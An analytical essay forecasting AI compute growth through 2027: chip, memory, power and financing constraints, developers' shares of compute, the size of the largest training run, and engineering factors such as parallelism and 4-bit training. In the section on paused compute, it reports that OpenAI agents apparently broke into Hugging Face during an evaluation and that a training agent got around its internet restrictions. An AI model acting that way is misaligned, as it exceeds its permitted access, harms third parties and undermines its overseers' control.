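In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

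Growth in additions is not the same as growth in the installed stock, which is the sum of all past additions minus retired chips. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, with data to January 2026, had the stock growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are compatible because the stock takes time to respond when additions slow down. In the following example, additions grow sixfold a year for a long time, slow to 2.5-fold for two years and then stop growing:

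| Year | Added during the year | Installed at year end | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 6.0× | 6.0× |
| 1 | 250 | 370 | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| 2 | 625 | 995 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 3 | 625 | 1,620 | 1.0× | 1.6× |

If yearly additions kept growing 2.5-fold, the stock would eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. In year 3, factories make no more chips than they did the year before, but the stock still grows by about 60%. If output stayed flat, the stock would grow by less than 40% in year 4 and more slowly each year after that. A forecaster who watches only the stock would therefore be late to notice that factory output had stopped growing.

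The example leaves out chip retirements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves them out, reasonably, because old chips make up little of a stock that grows this fast. Retirements would matter much more if production levelled off. The same database counts chips on delivery, so the capacity in operation is somewhat lower.

### What could ease supply, and when

TSMC's packaging expansion offers the nearest relief, but it is slowing. Capacity grew by almost 90% during 2025 and, on the estimates above, by a little over 40% during 2026. The expansion hasn't fully removed the constraint. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million because of a packaging shortage.

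New memory plants will take longer. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each one costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to open. Today's shortage is partly the result of earlier caution, as TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Memory companies have gone bankrupt in the past after building for demand that disappeared. Memory makers are now investing more, but most of the resulting supply will arrive in 2027 or later. In industry forecasts, the memory shortage lasts through at least 2027, and the chief executive of SK Hynix has said it could continue until 2030.

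Until then, memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but each gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area. CSIS also reports that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Even if they took everything that now goes into phones, PCs and cars, they would get a one-time increase of about 43%. SK Hynix had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output in advance, so a chip designer who didn't reserve HBM may be unable to buy more at any price.

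Nvidia is trying to prevent other shortages by paying for its suppliers' expansion. It made billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, with the new capacity due between 2027 and 2028 (Uko, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, 2026). These deals reduce the risk that a cheap part such as the substrate delays production, but none of them covers memory. They also reserve capacity for Nvidia, so some of its gain may come at its rivals' expense.

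Memory customers have made similar offers. Some have reportedly proposed to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. A customer's money can help a memory maker order machines sooner, but the total supply won't rise unless ASML builds more. TSMC needs them too. Its new plants take two to four years to build, and customers have already booked all the output of a planned plant in Arizona, although construction hasn't begun.

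Chips designed by Google and Amazon do less to ease supply limits than they seem to, because they need the same logic, packaging and HBM as Nvidia's. They mainly provide more computing power for the same money. Epoch AI's price estimates for late 2024 imply that Google paid about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for its TPU v6e, compared with about $25,000 for an H100. The TPU figure excludes Google's design costs, but the gap is still very large. Production of these chips can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of TPUs through Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose by 65% in one quarter to about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster. At that pace, a full year's output would be 3.2 million chips, short of the 4 million that analysts had once expected for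 2026.

### Power

AI chips can only be used if there is enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that one chip draws around 1,000 watts, and that servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. The 6.5 million chips in the worked example would therefore need about 13 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025.

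Chips' computation per watt improves by about 40% a year, so if the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.8-fold. Power capacity at the largest sites has so far grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, and improved efficiency explains nearly all of the difference. But records at single sites don't guarantee that the whole industry has enough power.

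Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS. OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had shifted from power to chips, though Microsoft had still named energy as its main concern a few months earlier. Which constraint a company faces depends on what it has already secured. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, faster than most chip plants. Grid connections and new power stations are less predictable, and a developer who can't get them may have to leave chips in a warehouse. The two constraints can also reinforce each other, because a company that expects a power shortage will order fewer chips, and chipmakers will then see less reason to expand.

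I expect chips rather than power to limit the global total in 2027, with power deciding where the chips go.

### Money

Capital spending is growing much faster than the cash that pays for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Reasonable changes to the method move that date by about a quarter. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's was not projected to do so until 2028.

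The five companies would not have to stop spending when their capital spending exceeded their cash flow, because all of them are profitable and can use savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If spending and cash flow were equal in late 2026 and both trends continued, the companies would need other sources for 28% of their capital spending in late 2027 and 48% in late 2028.

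Companies show signs of financial strain but also of continued willingness to spend. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Yet Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. An August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

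Further ahead, money looks like a harder limit. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. If investment grew by 70% a year, its share would approach 4% by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

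As before, we can roughly convert spending into chips using computation per dollar, which has doubled about every 2.5 years, a gain of 32% a year. If capital spending grows by 70%, it buys about 2.2 times as much new capacity as the year before. If spending grows only as fast as cash flow, it buys about 1.6 times as much. Rising memory prices would lower both numbers.

### An estimate for 2027

I expect additions in 2027 to be about 2.2 times those of 2026. That matches what the spending trend would buy and lies between the worked example's 2.1 for memory and 2.6 for packaging. It is slightly below the recent growth factor of 2.5 because the US designers can't take much more HBM from other buyers. An 80% range might run from 1.6, if investors refuse to cover the gap between spending and cash flow, to 2.8, if Rubin arrives in volume and memory supply grows faster than expected.

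Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the installed stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If the stock grew about 2.7-fold during the year, it would reach roughly 40 million by the end of 2026, an increase of about 25 million. In the central estimate, another 55 million would be added in 2027, bringing the stock to 95 million, with a range of 80 to 110 million. Because the starting figure is uncertain, the estimated growth in 2027 (2.4-fold, with a range of 2.0 to 2.75) is more reliable than the estimated total. A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could push the total far below the range. Only part of this capacity will be available to train the best models, because Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier developers.

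## Estimating how much computing power reaches one training run

The companies that build the best models use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and only a small part of what they use goes into any one training run. A forecast of training compute therefore depends on each company's share of the chips and how much of that share it devotes to a single run.

### Developers' shares at the end of 2025

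Josh You made the first detailed estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). He estimated that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, above the "more than 15 million" that Epoch AI had given in January. Starting from 20 million would raise the totals projected above for 2026 and 2027 by up to a third without changing the growth rates. Some of the chips were still in transit or awaiting installation. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

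Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has newer estimates for the five US developers with the most compute. They cover the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but need much of that capacity for other work. The figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

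| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× | 6% |
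| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× | 4% |
| Total | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | | 4.2× | 38% |

The five developers' computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the five had about half of that capacity.

The OpenAI estimate is the most solid, because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay before installation. The mix matters because, on Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of H100 servers provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents, while a gigawatt of the newer GB200 servers provides about 1.2 million. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's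 reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For 2024 the two methods agree less well, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

The other estimates need more guesswork. Anthropic's depends on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI, as a competitor, has reasons to pick a low number. One Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, which gives the estimate some independent support. For Google, Epoch AI started with a fleet of about 5 million H100-equivalents, assumed that 69% of it was running and assigned 46% of that to DeepMind. Google has said only that its cloud business gets around half of its machine-learning compute. Meta hasn't published how it splits compute between its AI lab and the systems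 that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate "vibe-sy".

### What changed in 2026

There is no comparable table for the end of 2026 yet, but there are spending figures. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

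We need prices to convert spending into capacity, and in 2026 they moved in both directions. With the usual yearly gain in computation per dollar, a threefold increase in spending buys almost four times the capacity. But rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual cost. We guess that OpenAI's capacity grew three- to fourfold in 2026 and Anthropic's four- to fivefold. Together they would have nearly 12 million H100-equivalents. If the world's operating stock grew 2.7-fold, as estimated above, it reached about 43 million, and the two companies' share rose from 18% to about 27%.

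### How long developers can outgrow the world

A developer that grows faster than the world's chip stock has to take a larger share of it each year:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)ᵗ

Epoch AI considers a case where two developers together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, so their share rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years. The result is sensitive to the world's growth rate, and the second column below uses the 2.4-fold growth estimated above for 2027.

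| Years from start | Share if the world grows 3× a year | Share if the world grows 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 33% |
| 2 | 36% | 56% |
| 3 | 47% | 93% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

The developers' share of the world's chips cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually stop rising, and their computing power will then grow only as fast as the world's. The practical ceiling is much lower, because other AI companies, Chinese developers and companies that run advertising systems will keep buying chips. With a ceiling of 50%, two companies that together held 27% in late 2026 would reach it in early 2028 if their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's grew 2.4-fold.

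However, growth in the world's computing power isn't fixed, because developers who can pay for more chips give suppliers a reason to build more. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year, well above the 70% trend used in the last section. The extra spending could delay the squeeze by a year or so, though some of it probably went on more expensive memory and the rest will take time to become working data centres.

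A rising share of world computing capacity can't sustain the leading developers' growth for long. Once that share stops rising, their computing power can grow fourfold a year only if world capacity does too. Even allowing for cheaper computation, spending would have to roughly triple each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029, or about 8% of the world's economic output.

Developers are already renting computing power from their competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. By October the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). SpaceX gave up capacity that its own AI lab could have used, so the deal did not increase the world's total computing power.

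### Customers, experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

Anthropic's stock-market filing allows a more detailed look. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate where the company's compute spending went:

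| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Research spending grew about twice as fast as spending on paying customers, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same period. But the last row includes some use of Claude by Anthropic's staff for their own work, and the filing doesn't give a figure for final runs.

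Suppose a developer with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 gave one final run 10% of its chips. With half of the total going to research, that is a fifth of the research budget. It comes to 170,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of the world's operating stock. For 100 days at 40% utilization, and with the 16-bit peak used earlier:

170,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

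Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to this section's estimate. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double this section's estimate if utilization stayed the same.

The match is only weak evidence of how developers usually divide their chips, though. At the same length and utilization, Grok 4 would have needed about 146,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI had only around 203,000 at the end of 2024. xAI had half as many chips as OpenAI but produced the largest known run by putting most of them into it. Developers choose what share of their chips goes to the final run, so they can quickly get a much bigger run by raising that share. Raising it from 10% to 40% would provide as much growth as a year at the fourfold annual rate, but a developer could do this only once.

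### Why final runs stalled while models improved

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, but no known run has used more compute than the one for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, although the company had built a cluster of 100,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

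Capability rose anyway, most likely because developers used their new chips for the many experiments that reinforcement learning requires instead of bigger pretraining runs like the one behind GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, so even if research's share fell from as much as 70% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, research compute still more than tripled. The size of the largest run is therefore a worse guide to capability than it was in 2023.

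Larger runs may also have taken place in secret. Developers of closed models rarely publish training compute, and Epoch AI has only limited data on such models after early 2025. If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 would be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI probably had six to seven million H100-equivalents by late 2026, enough for a run of that size. Using 10% of them for 100 days would give about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit.

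SpaceX disclosed in a May stock-market filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). By April the site had about 220,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 556,000 H100-equivalents. On the same 16-bit assumptions, all of these chips could perform roughly 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, almost four times the Grok 4 estimate. Whether SpaceXAI used them all, and for how long, isn't public.

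METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the speedup before publication, so readers can't tell how much of it came from bigger training runs. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

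### The 2030 projection, two years on

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 and settled on about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, and also where fourfold annual growth would lead. It got there by working out the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
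|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency (unavoidable delays between steps) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | a limit on how much work can run in parallel |

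Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second. It estimated that the run would need about 6 gigawatts, roughly 200 times the power used to train the largest Llama 3 model, for 5,000 times the computation. Power would grow less than computation because more efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer training by a factor of 3.

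Power for AI data centres has grown much faster than the report assumed. Its central projection was that AI data centres in North America would grow by 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, reaching about 6.5 gigawatts two years later. At OpenAI's average efficiency, the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide by then would have drawn about 18 gigawatts. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the US, so the country had at least 12 gigawatts, about twice the projection. OpenAI alone expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. For now, chips have become a tighter limit than power, mainly because of memory.

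Grok 4 was also ahead of schedule. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3 would have given about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, less than a third of the Grok 4 estimate. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from Grok 4 requires a further 400-fold increase, which means growing 3.0-fold a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 3.8-fold if it is the start.

Such a run still looks physically possible. Completing it in nine months, at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about 11 million H100-equivalents. If the world's operating stock reached 100 million at the end of 2027 and doubled in each of the next two years, the run would need less than 3% of the stock at the end of 2029. Epoch AI had allowed for one run to use 26% of all AI data-centre capacity, assuming that the largest company would hold a third of the capacity and devote 80% of its share to training. No developer the size of OpenAI is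 known to concentrate its chips like that. The projection is best read as an upper estimate of what a developer could do. The stall since Grok 4 is a reason to doubt that anyone will choose to do it on schedule.

### Lead times and the length of a run

Larger investments also take longer to arrange, by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, while buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and one costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

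The delay matters because investors like to see returns before paying for the next step. Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, whose compute stock was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but accounting for lengthening lead times moved the projected date to about 2035.

So far the slowdown hasn't happened. OpenAI's spending growth has risen to threefold, and companies have committed money long before seeing returns. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has committed about $895 billion, mostly over many years. Judging by its contracts, though, Anthropic's growth may slow. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, about 2.6 times its current rate of spending. Another year of fourfold growth would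 require new deals or more short-term capacity at a higher price.

A developer could instead train for longer. Run lengths have grown by about 20% a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's projection assumed two to nine months. But a long run locks in old methods, and a simple formula gives the best compromise. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and a fixed number of chips, and can't change its methods after the run begins. If better methods multiply efficiency by g each year, a run of T years yields effective compute proportional to

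T ÷ gᵀ

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. With tenfold annual progress in methods, the best length is about five months, and with threefold progress, about eleven. Developers can change some things partway through, which favours longer runs, but a growing supply of chips favours starting later. Lengthening a 100-day run might therefore double or triple its compute, but not add much beyond that.

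### Compute held back on purpose

In 2026 developers also paused some training for safety reasons. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. It then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

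OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for work with tools, so it is clearly running its best models that way again. The release doesn't establish that all training has resumed, because much of the model's training could have happened before the pause. Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 since its pause, and METR's findings suggest that the company's overall pace is still rising.

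Short pauses have little effect on the total. For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay reduces the compute it has at a given date by about 5%, and a three-month delay reduces it by about 30%. If customers are waiting for computing power, as Anthropic says its customers are, the chips stay in use during a pause. A pause would matter much more if it stopped experiments for months, or if regulators made it compulsory.

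### The largest run of 2027

By mid-2027 the leading developer should have around 10 million H100-equivalents. If it uses 10% of them for one run for about 120 days at 40% utilization, the run would total 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 8 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. A reasonable central estimate for the largest run completed by the end of 2027 is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the training compute of Grok 4. That implies growth of about 2.6-fold a year since July 2025, about half the earlier rate.

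An 80% range might go from 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸. The low end applies if developers keep most of their new chips for experiments and customers, and the high end applies if one of them doubles the share it uses for a final run, trains in 8-bit and runs for five months. This forecast may be hard to score because the company that completes the run may never publish its size.

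## Estimating what systems engineering adds per chip

The forecast for the largest training run of 2027 assumed that chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. Engineers can recover some of the other 60% without waiting for new memory plants, but much of the loss comes from how chips and large models work.

### Where the peak speed goes

A chip's arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory. They spend almost all their time waiting for data when a model writes text for a single user. A forum post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model spread over 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. They wait far less during training, because the chips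 process thousands of tokens each time they read the parameters. Even so, an older Asterisk article, *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, put memory access at 40% of training time for the most efficient models.

Chips also lose time waiting for each other. All the chips in a large run normally finish one step before any starts the next, so one slow chip can delay thousands. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions to training, cites measurements in which background tasks and network faults slowed language-model training by about 35% on average.

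Chips repeat some of their arithmetic because engineers often save memory by having them discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the performance of training systems, gives figures for a Google run on 6,144 TPUs. The hardware ran at 57.8% of its peak, but useful training arithmetic accounted for only 46.2% of peak. The formula for training compute uses the lower figure.

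### Splitting a model across chips

At 16 bits per number, the parameters of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 GB, but an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Engineers therefore have to divide the work among chips, and each way of dividing it reduces speed somewhat.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each handle a full copy of the model. Each group processes different text and computes an adjustment to the parameters, and the groups then average their adjustments. They only need to do this once per step, so this method tolerates slow connections best.

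Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications so that each chip calculates part of every layer. The chips then have to exchange results within each layer, many times per step. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where connections are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. The first chip processes a small batch of text, passes its output to the second and starts on another small batch. The later chips have nothing to do at the start of a step, and the earlier ones have nothing to do at certain points near the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a formula for the waste:

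idle time ÷ working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of chips in the pipeline, M is the number of small batches, and V is the number of separate slices of the model that each chip holds. With 4 chips, 12 batches and one slice each, idle time is 25% of working time. Giving each chip two slices halves the idle time, but the chips must pass results along twice as often.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and each token travels to the few experts that process it and back. If too many tokens go to the same expert, its chip becomes the bottleneck. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that uses 22 of the 512 experts in a layer for each token. This saves much arithmetic, but the chips must still store all 512 experts and carry the traffic between them,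 so utilization can fall even as the model gets cheaper to train. The saving counts as software progress, so also counting it as an improvement in utilization would be double-counting.

Engineers can reduce the time chips spend waiting by running some of the communication during calculation. Meta's system fetched the parameters for upcoming layers while the chips were still working on earlier ones. Its utilization fell from 43% on about 8,000 chips to 41% on about 16,000, because Meta kept the total amount of text per step the same. With twice as many groups of chips, each group had less work between exchanges.

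### Why 8-bit training didn't double the speed

Comparing utilization between runs can mislead, because the peak speed in the denominator changes. These are four measured cases:

| Run | Chips | Arithmetic | Share of peak | Useful trillion FLOP per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU v4 | 6,144 | 16-bit | 46% | 127 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 16-bit | 49% | 154 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | about 400 |
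| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 H100s | 8-bit | 20% | 390 |

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculated the LLaMA percentage from the training speed Meta published. The Behemoth speed comes from Meta's announcement, as quoted by the forum writer Vladimir Nesov.

Meta moved from 16-bit arithmetic for Llama 3 to 8-bit for Behemoth, which doubled each chip's peak speed, but the actual speed per chip barely changed, so utilization halved. Behemoth was a mixture-of-experts model trained on twice as many chips, so 16-bit training might have been even slower. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 8-bit training can readily reach 40% utilization.

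Faster arithmetic only shortens the part of a step that consists of arithmetic. If that part takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole step speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If multiplications take two-thirds of the time and become twice as fast, the whole computation runs 1.5 times as fast. The speedup could not exceed 3 times, however fast the multiplications became.

### From 8 bits to 4

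Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two or three times as fast as 8-bit numbers, depending on the version. A 4-bit number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so Nvidia's format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scale. If the largest number in a block is 12, the chip divides the whole block by 2 before rounding and multiplies by 2 afterwards.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how Nvidia tested this format by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once mainly in 4-bit arithmetic and once in 8-bit. The 4-bit run needed several safeguards. The researchers kept about 16% of the main layers in 16-bit, because training broke down when every layer used 4-bit. They mixed unusually large values with their neighbours so that one outlier wouldn't make the rest of its block less precise. They also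 rounded some numbers up or down at random in a way that is right on average. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 in 30% of cases and 2 in the rest.

The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for the 8-bit one. It did slightly better in mathematics and about three points worse in coding, a gap the researchers suspect is noise. Its loss was a little over 1.5% higher at the end of training. The experiment tested accuracy and doesn't show how much faster a full training run would be.

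*Nemotron 3 Ultra* used the method at what Nvidia believes is the largest scale so far. To check whether the 4-bit format made the model worse, the team copied the partly trained model at three points (after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens), switched each copy to 16-bit and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. Training broke down at one stage, but switching to 16-bit didn't fix it, so the 4-bit format probably wasn't the cause.

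Taken at face value, a gap of 0.4% could still cancel a twofold gain in speed. Under the corrected Chinchilla scaling law, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a total loss of 1.878, of which only 0.061 is reducible. Adding 0.4% to the total would put the model level with one trained on about half the compute. However, the copies pulled ahead within 74 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the training up to the last of those points. In the 2025 experiment, switching to 16-bit near the end also narrowed the gap. A developer can therefore probably do most of a run in 4-bit and close much of the gap with little extra compute.

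So far, the evidence covers pretraining much better than reinforcement learning. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (October 2026) compares 4-bit methods on medium-sized models, but does not cover post-training or larger production runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek released V4 Pro with its experts in 4-bit and its attention layers in 8-bit. This suggests DeepSeek is confident in narrow formats for running a model, but it could have trained V4 Pro in wider ones.

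Narrow numbers also save memory, which can help on older chips with no 4-bit arithmetic units. With the memory saved, chips can store more intermediate results and recalculate fewer of them. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) applies this idea to a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671-billion-parameter design.

### Failures and restarts

When Meta trained its OPT model on 992 A100s, it had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) calculates that failures wasted 56% of the training time. Llama 3 used about 16 times as many chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, yet it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Hardware caused most of the unplanned stops. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only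 three times.

These figures imply that Meta lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 27 minutes, and losing 17 minutes each time would waste about 60% of the run. To be productive 97% of the time, the run would have to recover from each interruption in about 50 seconds.

The assumption that failures grow in proportion to the number of chips may be too pessimistic. *TrainMover* cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many chips but had an interval about a third as long. But these were different clusters, and the smaller one may have been less reliable.

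After a failure, a training system reloads its last saved state, so engineers save more often and keep spare machines ready. They can also copy the state from healthy chips nearby instead of from distant storage. All of this gets harder as clusters grow, so a developer that keeps useful time at 90% while using six times as many chips has improved its engineering a lot.

### Keeping chips busy in reinforcement learning

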